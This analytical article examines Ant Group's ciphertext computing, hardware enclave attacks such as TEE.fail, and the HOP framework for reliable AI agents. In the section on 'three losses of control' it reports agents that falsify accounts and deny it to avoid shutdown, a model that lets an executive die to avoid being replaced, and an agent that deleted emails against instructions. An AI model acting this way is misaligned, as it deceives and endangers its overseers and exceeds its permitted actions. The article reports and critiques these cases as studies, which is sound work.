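A result can leave the domain only through a gateway. The system records which data went into each result, and the gateway checks that every owner of that data has given permission. If an insurer trains a model on its own claims and two hospitals' records, both hospitals have to agree before the model can leave. The hospitals make that decision themselves, so one could still expose its records by approving a result from which others can work them out.

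Four trusted parts support this process, and each closes a route that an administrator could otherwise use:

- Keys: encryption achieves little if the cloud's administrator holds the decryption key, so the data owner and the trusted key system control it.
- Accounts: an administrator who can reassign accounts could impersonate the hospital and ask for its data, so the system ties each account to verified identity and keys.
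- Applications: someone could replace an approved program with one that copies the data, so the system verifies programs before they enter.
- Logs: an administrator who can delete records of what happened could hide a theft, so the system prevents deletion.

Ciphertext computing applies Wei's 2018 principle of non-bypassable security to a data centre. The checkpoints are the key system and the gateway, and the person trying to bypass them may be the machine's operator.

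### Hosting and querying encrypted language models

Ant applied the approach to language models in July 2024, when it launched SecretFlow Cloud at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Its press release, which the Italian news agency ANSA carried, describes two services. One lets a company encrypt a model it owns and place it on a rented server without exposing the model to the server's operator. The other lets users send the model questions without showing the operator the questions or the answers. Both services depend on GPUs that run the model inside an enclave.

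Wei said in the release that companies often keep language models on their own premises to protect their data, which raises costs and limits the quality of the service. Ant claimed that a customer could have a protected model running in as little as ten minutes, and that GPU enclaves brought cost and speed notably closer to those of unprotected models, but it gave no figure for the remaining gap. By September 2026, 钛媒体 was reporting that the protection also covered company knowledge bases and AI agents' memory and intermediate results.

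Adoption has been slower than the launch suggested. In 2024 Ant listed insurance, rural finance, healthcare and public services among the industries using its technology. Yet Liu Qianwei told 科技行者 in September 2026 that ciphertext computing was still not in use at scale, and that moving beyond pilot projects would depend on standards, key technologies and national data infrastructure. Encryption may not be the largest expense. In *专访蚂蚁集团韦韬：企业AI转型的核心战场在数据* (2026), an interview with the Chinese data-industry outlet 数据猿, Wei attributed 20 percent of the cost of such projects to infrastructure, 30 percent to combining and refining the data, and 50 percent to putting it to use.

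### The 1.21 figure

To show that ciphertext computing is practical, Wei mainly cites a test on TPC-DS, a standard benchmark for business data analysis. According to 钛媒体, he said that a complex analysis of one terabyte of data took about 1.21 times as long from start to finish as it did in plaintext, and that the total cost could stay within 1.5 times the plaintext cost. In the 数据猿 interview, he said older methods such as MPC and federated learning cost a hundred or a thousand times as much as plaintext computing, or more.

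If these multiples apply to time, a job that takes 100 minutes in plaintext would take 121 minutes with ciphertext computing. A hundredfold slowdown would stretch it to about a week, and a thousandfold slowdown to about ten weeks, which is probably too long for a bank to consider running it.

Neither account gives the processors, the database software or the settings of the plaintext run. Those details matter because if the plaintext system spends most of its time waiting for its disks, the comparison will hide much of the time that encryption adds. The industry body TPC, which owns the benchmark, lists three recent company results for version 4 of TPC-DS, two from Alibaba Cloud and one from Tencent Cloud. All three are for databases a hundred times larger than Ant's, and TPC warns against comparing results across sizes, so they cannot be used to check Ant's figure.

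Outsiders have assessed other parts of Ant's work, but they did not repeat the speed test. 钛媒体 reports that the system passed a compliance test at level four of China's five-level cybersecurity scheme, and in February 2026 the work won a first prize for science and technology from Zhejiang province. CertiK, a security company, announced that it had formally verified HyperEnclave, an enclave system built at Ant, by proving mathematically that it meets a specification.

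The figure is still believable. A job that takes 1.21 times as long runs at about 83 percent of plaintext speed. Wang, Li and colleagues built Operon, a framework for enclave databases on Alibaba Cloud, and measured 71 to 97 percent of plaintext performance. They used a different benchmark, TPC-C, made up of short transactions such as placing an order, so their result shows only that overheads of this size are possible.

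Wei's figure for older methods is rougher. The overhead of MPC varies greatly with the task and the network. In basic federated learning, each party trains on its own readable data at ordinary speed, so a hundredfold slowdown is unlikely unless the parties add encryption. For homomorphic encryption, the figure is too low. *"长安链"攻克同态加密计算加速芯片关键技术* (田瑞颖, 2026) reports that it is more than 10,000 times slower than computing on plaintext. The article describes a new chip at least ten times as efficient as the best existing designs, but a tenfold gain would still leave homomorphic encryption about a thousand times slower than plaintext.

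The larger problem with Wei's comparison is that the methods do not offer the same protection. MPC is slow because it never puts the data in readable form on any single machine, whereas ciphertext computing is fast because it does, and its users rely on the hardware to keep the operator out. Buyers also cannot tell from the Chinese term, 密态计算, which kind of protection they are getting. Another Chinese company, 荆华密算, sells a product under the same term but says its AI model works on encrypted data without decrypting it and needs no foreign GPU enclaves. A promotional article, 中华网's *践行总体国家安全观，荆华密算亮相2026WAIC，以密态计算让AI“好用”更“敢用’* (2026), puts the usual slowdown at a thousandfold and says the company has cut it to a commercially usable level, but gives no figure for that level.

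### Trusting the chip and the building

Wei says his system requires no new trusted party ("主体信任零新增"). He means that raw data and anything derived from it cannot leave without the supplier's explicit consent, and that the platform's administrators cannot access either. The hospital would not have to trust the insurer, the cloud company or Ant's staff.

The hospital would still have to trust the chip maker. Intel's *Ant Group Develops Confidential Computing for SaaS* describes Ant services that protect customer data and AI models with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for shielding whole virtual machines. The hospital would also depend on the code of the key system and the gateway, and attestation would not reveal flaws in that code.

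Wei could reply that a hospital with Intel servers in its own basement already relies on Intel's honesty, as it would in a cloud that uses the same chips. But the cloud adds a physical risk, because the chip has to withstand people who can open the machine, while the hospital's own servers are behind a locked door.

In October 2025, Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* showed that current chips may not keep the data in their enclaves secret. It presents an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. They then used those keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for GPUs, so AI workloads could run without an enclave. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier but worked only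 on an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD published advisories in response, according to SecurityWeek. Both companies consider such physical attacks outside what their enclaves are designed to resist.

Ciphertext computing uses attestation to determine which machines may use the data, so someone with a stolen attestation key could make an unprotected server pass the check and then read whatever the data owners allowed it to process. The attack requires physical access, so a hacker or administrator with only remote access could not carry it out. But some of the cloud operator's staff have physical access, and they are among the people the system is meant to exclude. A data owner can reduce the risk by requiring that the servers be in a building it trusts, but that partly restores the physical boundary Wei wants to replace. Neither 钛媒体 nor 数据猿 reports him discussing these attacks.

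MPC avoids this weakness if the servers belong to organisations that will not collude, since an attacker who breaks into one server gets only random shares. It would be sensible to use MPC for small calculations on the most sensitive data and enclaves for large jobs, and SecretFlow supports both. *Confidential Computing Techniques in Neural Network Training and Inference*, an April 2026 review from the Harbin Institute of Technology, concluded that it is still difficult to balance efficiency, security and generality with existing methods.

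### Wei's legal argument

People who hold data will not put it into even a secure system if they fear liability for sharing it. In the 数据猿 interview, Wei drew on two Chinese legal texts to argue that the law can remove that fear.

Wei credits the Electronic Signature Law of 2004 with establishing that technical reliability can create legal effect. Under that law, a reliable electronic signature counts as much as a handwritten one. The tests of reliability include whether the signer alone controlled the data used to sign and whether later changes can be detected. Wei says ciphertext computing meets the law's demand for technical reliability, and it does resemble a reliable signature in that the data owner controls a key and administrators cannot erase the system's logs. But the law deals with whether a person signed a document. Lawmakers or courts would have to extend the principle before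 a hospital could share records on the ground that the technology is good enough.

Wei reads the regulations on sharing government data, issued in May 2025, as establishing that compliance brings exemption from liability (合规即免责). The department that receives data is responsible for keeping it secure while using it, and the department that supplied it is not liable if it met its own obligations. He calls this exemption the key to getting public data to circulate, and says he is working for further changes as a member of an expert committee that advises on national data policy.

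The regulations cover sharing between government departments, so they do not protect a private hospital that supplies records to an insurer. A wider exemption would also need to cover what happens when the technology fails. If an attacker uses a stolen attestation key to read the hospital's records, the patients lose their privacy even though the hospital may have followed every rule and the insurer may have done nothing wrong. The gateway requires permission only from the hospital, not from the patients.

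## Making language models and agents reliable enough for professional work

Encryption can hide a hospital's records from a cloud operator, but it does not stop an AI model from misreading them. In December 2025 Wei said that automating work requires at least 99 percent reliability, and that language models reach 70 to 85 percent on simple tasks.

The gap is wider than it looks because professional work takes many steps. Suppose a job has ten steps, each succeeds or fails independently, and any mistake spoils the result.

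| Success rate at each step | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time still fails about 10 percent of ten-step jobs. Getting 99 percent of those jobs right requires about 99.9 percent reliability at each step. This calculation somewhat overstates the failure rate for agents that notice an early mistake and go back to fix it.

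Wei's estimates are also a year old and describe earlier models. By September 2026, Ant's security lab had a nearly perfect score on CyberGym, which is much harder than a simple task. But a computer can immediately check whether a CyberGym answer works, and few insurance claims can be checked that way. According to 钛媒体, Wei still compared general models to a good undergraduate that month, because settling a claim requires the specific contract, the latest records and the rules that apply.

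### Three losses of control

Wei sorts agent failures into three "losses of control" (三重失控), which 网易's *让智能体自主探索而不越界，蚂蚁密算开源可信原生智能体HOP 3.0* (2026) summarises. People lose control of AI when agents produce work faster than anyone can review it. AI loses control of itself when it skips steps, oversteps its authority or gets lost in a long task. Companies lose control of their data when an agent's context (the text it is working from) has no boundaries and confidential material leaks out.

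As evidence of people losing control, Wei told 数据猿 about an experiment in which researchers warned agents that their company might fail and that they would be switched off if it did. He said every leading agent, "without exception" (无一例外), falsified the accounts and denied it when questioned. The claim is hard to check because he didn't name the study or the models, or say how many runs there were. It would be false if even one leading agent had behaved honestly.

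In Wei's other example, an overheating server room endangers a chief technology officer who is about to replace the system. The agent decides within two seconds to cause the officer's death, then spends its remaining time looking for a cover story. This closely resembles a scenario in Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which tested 16 models from several developers. In that scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room, and the model could cancel the alarm that would bring help. Most of the models were willing to cancel it, but the researchers called the setup extremely contrived. If this was Wei's source, he leaves out that the models behaved differently and that the setup was artificial. Both of his examples concern what a model will do under pressure, which is a different problem from work piling up faster than people can review it.

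Wei has better evidence for AI losing control of itself. He says agents lack an overall view of a long task, cannot return to an earlier correct state and have no guarantee that repeated fixes will converge. Each fix uses up part of the context, until the original intention no longer fits. *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (崔爽, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 that closely fits this account. An executive connected the agent OpenClaw to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During a long task, the software compressed its context and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails in bulk, and the executive had to shut down the computer to stop it.

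In September 2026 Wei said that when people write red lines (things an agent must never do) in natural language, models violate them more than 80 percent of the time. 钛媒体 gives no source for the figure, and its meaning depends on what he was counting. An agent that breaks a rule in only 2 percent of its actions has about an 80 percent chance of breaking it at least once in 80 actions. That would be serious for a rule against deleting databases, but it is very different from ignoring four instructions out of five.

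Wei cited a 2025 IBM report as showing that 12 percent of breaches worldwide were related to AI, and said that fewer than 3 percent of companies' production systems used AI at the time. IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches gives a similar figure of 13 percent, but this is the share of organisations studied that reported a breach of an AI model or application. Wei's comparison makes AI look at least four times as risky as its share of use would suggest, but Wei gave no source for the 3 percent, and the 12 and 3 percent figures may count different things.

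The direction is still plausible. 钛媒体 cites IBM's July 2026 report, according to which 43 percent of breaches, twice the previous year's share, involved "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval. A framework for building agents would do little about that, since those employees are already working around the company's systems.

### How a High-Order Program works

Wei attributes much of the problem to how people instruct agents. Most agents today combine "skills", which are written in ordinary language, with a "harness", the code that runs the model and its tools. At a September 2026 briefing covered by 科技行者, Ant Cryptographic Computing said that business experts cannot read the harness and programmers have no time to review the code, which AI increasingly writes, so nobody can confirm that the whole process is correct.

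The company's High-Order Program framework (HOP, 高阶程序) replaces both with a specification that people and agents can read. The company released the first version as open source in July 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. A specification contains only sequences, branches and loops, with no jumps. Ordinary code handles rigid rules, such as how many checks an operating theatre must make, and the model handles questions that need judgment. Wei compares a conventional agent to a master craftsman who works through a job with an apprentice, doing whatever comes to mind. He says HOP is more like a production line where each station can experiment but nobody can skip the inspections.

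Version 3.0 uses an idea from databases, where a program can try out a group of changes and make them permanent only with a final "commit". The agent explores in a sandbox where it can undo its actions. The result must pass an independent check before it reaches the commit step, the only step where the agent can do something irreversible.

Take an invented claim for 8,000 yuan after a hospital stay. The policy pays 80 percent of covered costs above the first 1,000 yuan, and the bill lists a 600-yuan scan twice. A specification might run like this, in plain English rather than HOP's own notation:

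```
for each document:
    read the dates and amounts              (model)
    check that the amounts match the total  (code)
if the policy had lapsed:
    draft a refusal                         (code)
otherwise:
    judge which costs are covered           (model)
    check each judgment against the policy  (separate check)
    calculate the payment                   (code)
verify the whole decision                   (code or a person)
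commit: send the decision and any payment
```

If the model reads one of the 600-yuan charges as 6,000, the amounts will not match the total and the model has to read the page again. The second scan is harder because it may be a billing error or a genuine repeat, and the model has to determine which from the doctor's notes. If it finds an error, the code calculates (7,400 − 1,000) × 0.8 = 5,120 yuan instead of 5,600. The agent writes only drafts until the last line. Both refusals and payments have to pass the final verification because it comes after the two branches rejoin. This applies Wei's older principle of non-bypassable security to an agent.

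Successful specifications then become company property. At first the model and an expert work out a specification together. Later the system tries specifications that have already worked and goes back to exploring if they fail. In the last stage it runs a proven one entirely as fixed code. Wei presents this as a way for companies to keep knowledge that would otherwise leave with their staff. But an old specification may give a wrong answer on a new kind of claim without failing any check, and then the system would not go back to exploring.

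If an agent exploring in a sandbox sends a medical record to an external service, the sandbox can't undo the disclosure the way it can restore a deleted file. The company relies on ciphertext computing to protect the data, and exploration is safe only if the sandbox also controls what the agent can send out.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the model succeeds at 90 percent of steps, and a check catches nine errors in ten and allows one retry. The model gets 90 percent of steps right at once. The check catches 9 of the remaining 10 percent, and the retry fixes nine-tenths of those:

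0.90 + (0.10 × 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.981

Over ten steps, the chance of a correct result rises from 35 percent to about 83 percent. If the system stops and calls a person when a retry also fails the check, it will stop in about 8 percent of jobs. A company should worry more about the nearly 10 percent that will finish with an unnoticed error.

The gain depends heavily on how many errors the check catches. If it catches only half, the chance of a correct result over ten steps falls to about 57 percent. A second model, or the same model asked again, may well misread the doctor's notes the same way the first did. Even with the better check, the model must get about 94 percent of steps right unaided for each step to reach 99 percent accuracy. The calculation also assumes that the check never rejects correct work.

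### The pilots and the company's figures

李 (2025), in *【2025WAIC】蚂蚁密算开源高阶程序HOP框架 探索大模型可靠应用*, reports early uses of HOP in financial risk control, network intrusion detection and the search for duplicate medical charges. The finance project turned banks' standard procedures for exploring data and for building and tuning risk models into programs that a language model could run. The company said this shortened the work while keeping accuracy high, and that reliability and speed improved markedly across the pilots. It published no error rates or times for any of the three, so there is evidence that HOP has been tried on real problems but not of how well it worked. Assessing the intrusion detection pilot would require at least the number of attacks HOP missed and the number of false alarms it raised.

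The company's published figures come from software development. ITBear's *蚂蚁密算WAIC发布HOP 3.0* (2026) reports that with HOP 3.0 a complex development process reached 100 percent for completeness of the required outputs, success of generation and consistency of the code with the requirements. It also reports that token use fell by 13 percent, and that failures fell by 50 percent for strong models and by 91.7 percent for ordinary ones.

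Neither ITBear nor 网易 gives the number of trials or defines a failure. Some failures evidently remained after the generation errors disappeared, so the two must be different. A drop from twelve failures to one would be a 91.7 percent reduction, and a drop from two to one would be 50 percent. The trial may have been much larger, but the percentages alone cannot rule out a very small one.

Wei argues that if the specification records the goal, the progress and the rules, the model needs to handle only one limited step at a time. He says that Qwen3.0 27B, a model with about 27 billion parameters, can now do complex tasks that used to need models with hundreds of billions or even a trillion. The mechanism is sensible and consistent with the larger improvement for ordinary models. Using smaller models would also affect the price. 吴 (2026), in *蚂蚁密算发布高阶智能体架构HOP 3.0*, quotes Wei as saying that the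 final aim is AI that industries know how to use, can afford and dare to rely on.

HOP is now part of Trusted Intelligence Fabric (可信智能Fabric), a four-layer architecture the company launched in April 2026. Users talk to specialist agents in the top layer. In the second layer, a "colony" of smaller agents divides up the work, using a third layer of knowledge bases, tools and data. Ciphertext computing in the bottom layer protects the whole system. In September the company opened 密算一号, a cloud platform built on the Fabric, to a first group of selected customers. It supports data preparation, queries of company data, and analysis and modelling. Dividing work among many agents adds steps and handovers, so the Fabric needs HOP's checks more than a single agent would.

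### Where structure stops helping

Wei credits the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra with showing in 1968 that sequence, branch and loop are enough to express any logic, but Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini had proved this in 1966. Wei then says that nobody can bypass the important checks in a program built this way, which does not follow. The theorem covers every program, including bad ones, so a program that jumps over a check has an equivalent that avoids the check with a branch. In the claim above, a programmer could, without using a jump, let every refusal go out unchecked by moving the final verification inside the "otherwise" branch.

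Dijkstra's own argument supports Wei's case better. Dijkstra objected to jumps because they make it hard to tell from a program's text what it will do when it runs. A claims expert can read a structured specification and notice that refusals skip the verification, which would be much harder to spot in a mixture of prompts and harness code. *Agentspex* (2026) similarly introduces a language for writing agents' tasks with explicit control flow, on the grounds that open-ended prompting leaves the order of work implicit and the agent hard to control.

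Order does not make the judgments correct, however. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), a paper on using language models to analyse software, points out that using a separate program to verify a model's answers works only when the program can validate them. For many questions, such as whether an outside component is safe, a suitable verifier is too hard to build or the evidence is hard to formalise. Insurance raises many such questions. Code can confirm that a bill adds up, but two doctors may disagree on whether a treatment was necessary. The specification can also be wrong, like a badly written checkpoint in Wei's 2018 scheme, and HOP will then apply the mistake to every claim.

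Wei replies that individual people also make mistakes and imagine things, yet over thousands of years people have developed engineering methods that let them land on the Moon. HOP uses two of those methods, standard procedures and checklists. Chen Chun (陈纯), a Zhejiang University professor who spoke at the same 2025 launch, went further and said that hallucination inevitably comes with intelligence. He argued that a model that never hallucinated would be only a retrieval tool.

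This is a good argument for not waiting until models are perfect. But an engineer and an inspector with different training and something to lose are likely to make different mistakes, whereas two copies of a model may well make the same one. 环球网's *探索AI时代数据安全流通新范式* (2025) reports a related comparison, which likens the language model to a new kind of processor and HOP agents to the operating system that manages it. However, engineers can build on a processor because it almost never gets a sum wrong, and a language model is much less reliable.

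### Who pays for a mistake

Wei does not think liability for AI's errors is a new question, since ordinary software and cloud services raise it too. He told 数据猿 that the present answer is contracts combined with insurance for AI businesses, and that absolute safety would cost more than anyone could bear. Companies would first run AI alongside their existing process and collect data on how often it fails to show that it is reliable, and insurers would then follow.

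Running the two side by side is the most practical part of his plan, because it would supply the figures that the pilots lack. The comparison need not take long. A system that is right exactly 99 percent of the time has only about a 5 percent chance of handling 300 cases without a mistake, so 300 correct cases in a row would be fair evidence that a system meets Wei's standard. The test cases would have to resemble those the system would handle later, and the company would have to test again whenever it changed the model.

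Insurance is harder. Car insurers can set premiums because most crashes are unrelated, but if a thousand companies use the same model and an update makes it misread a common form, they may all claim in the same week. Insurance also pays after the harm, which suits a mistaken payment better than a wrong diagnosis.

### AI as an "intelligence engine"

In October 2026, Wei said on the video podcast 赛博对话 that AI is a general "intelligence engine" (通用智力引擎) that will reach almost every field, according to 新浪财经. He said that at work it offers its own opinions, occasionally slacks off, and is becoming more of a colleague than a passive tool. He also described it as a good teacher for people studying on their own, which makes learning much cheaper. He thinks how much AI achieves will depend on how people choose to use it.

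Wei had sounded less relaxed in the spring, when he told 数据猿 that a month of progress now felt like a year of progress before. He said that AI was racing ahead without brakes and that it speeds up its own development as it grows stronger. He also compared it to an immature teenager whom others can easily manipulate. These remarks come close to the worries of people who fear an AI catastrophe, but Wei called for better engineering inside companies. In that interview, he did not propose limits on developing stronger models or agreements between countries.
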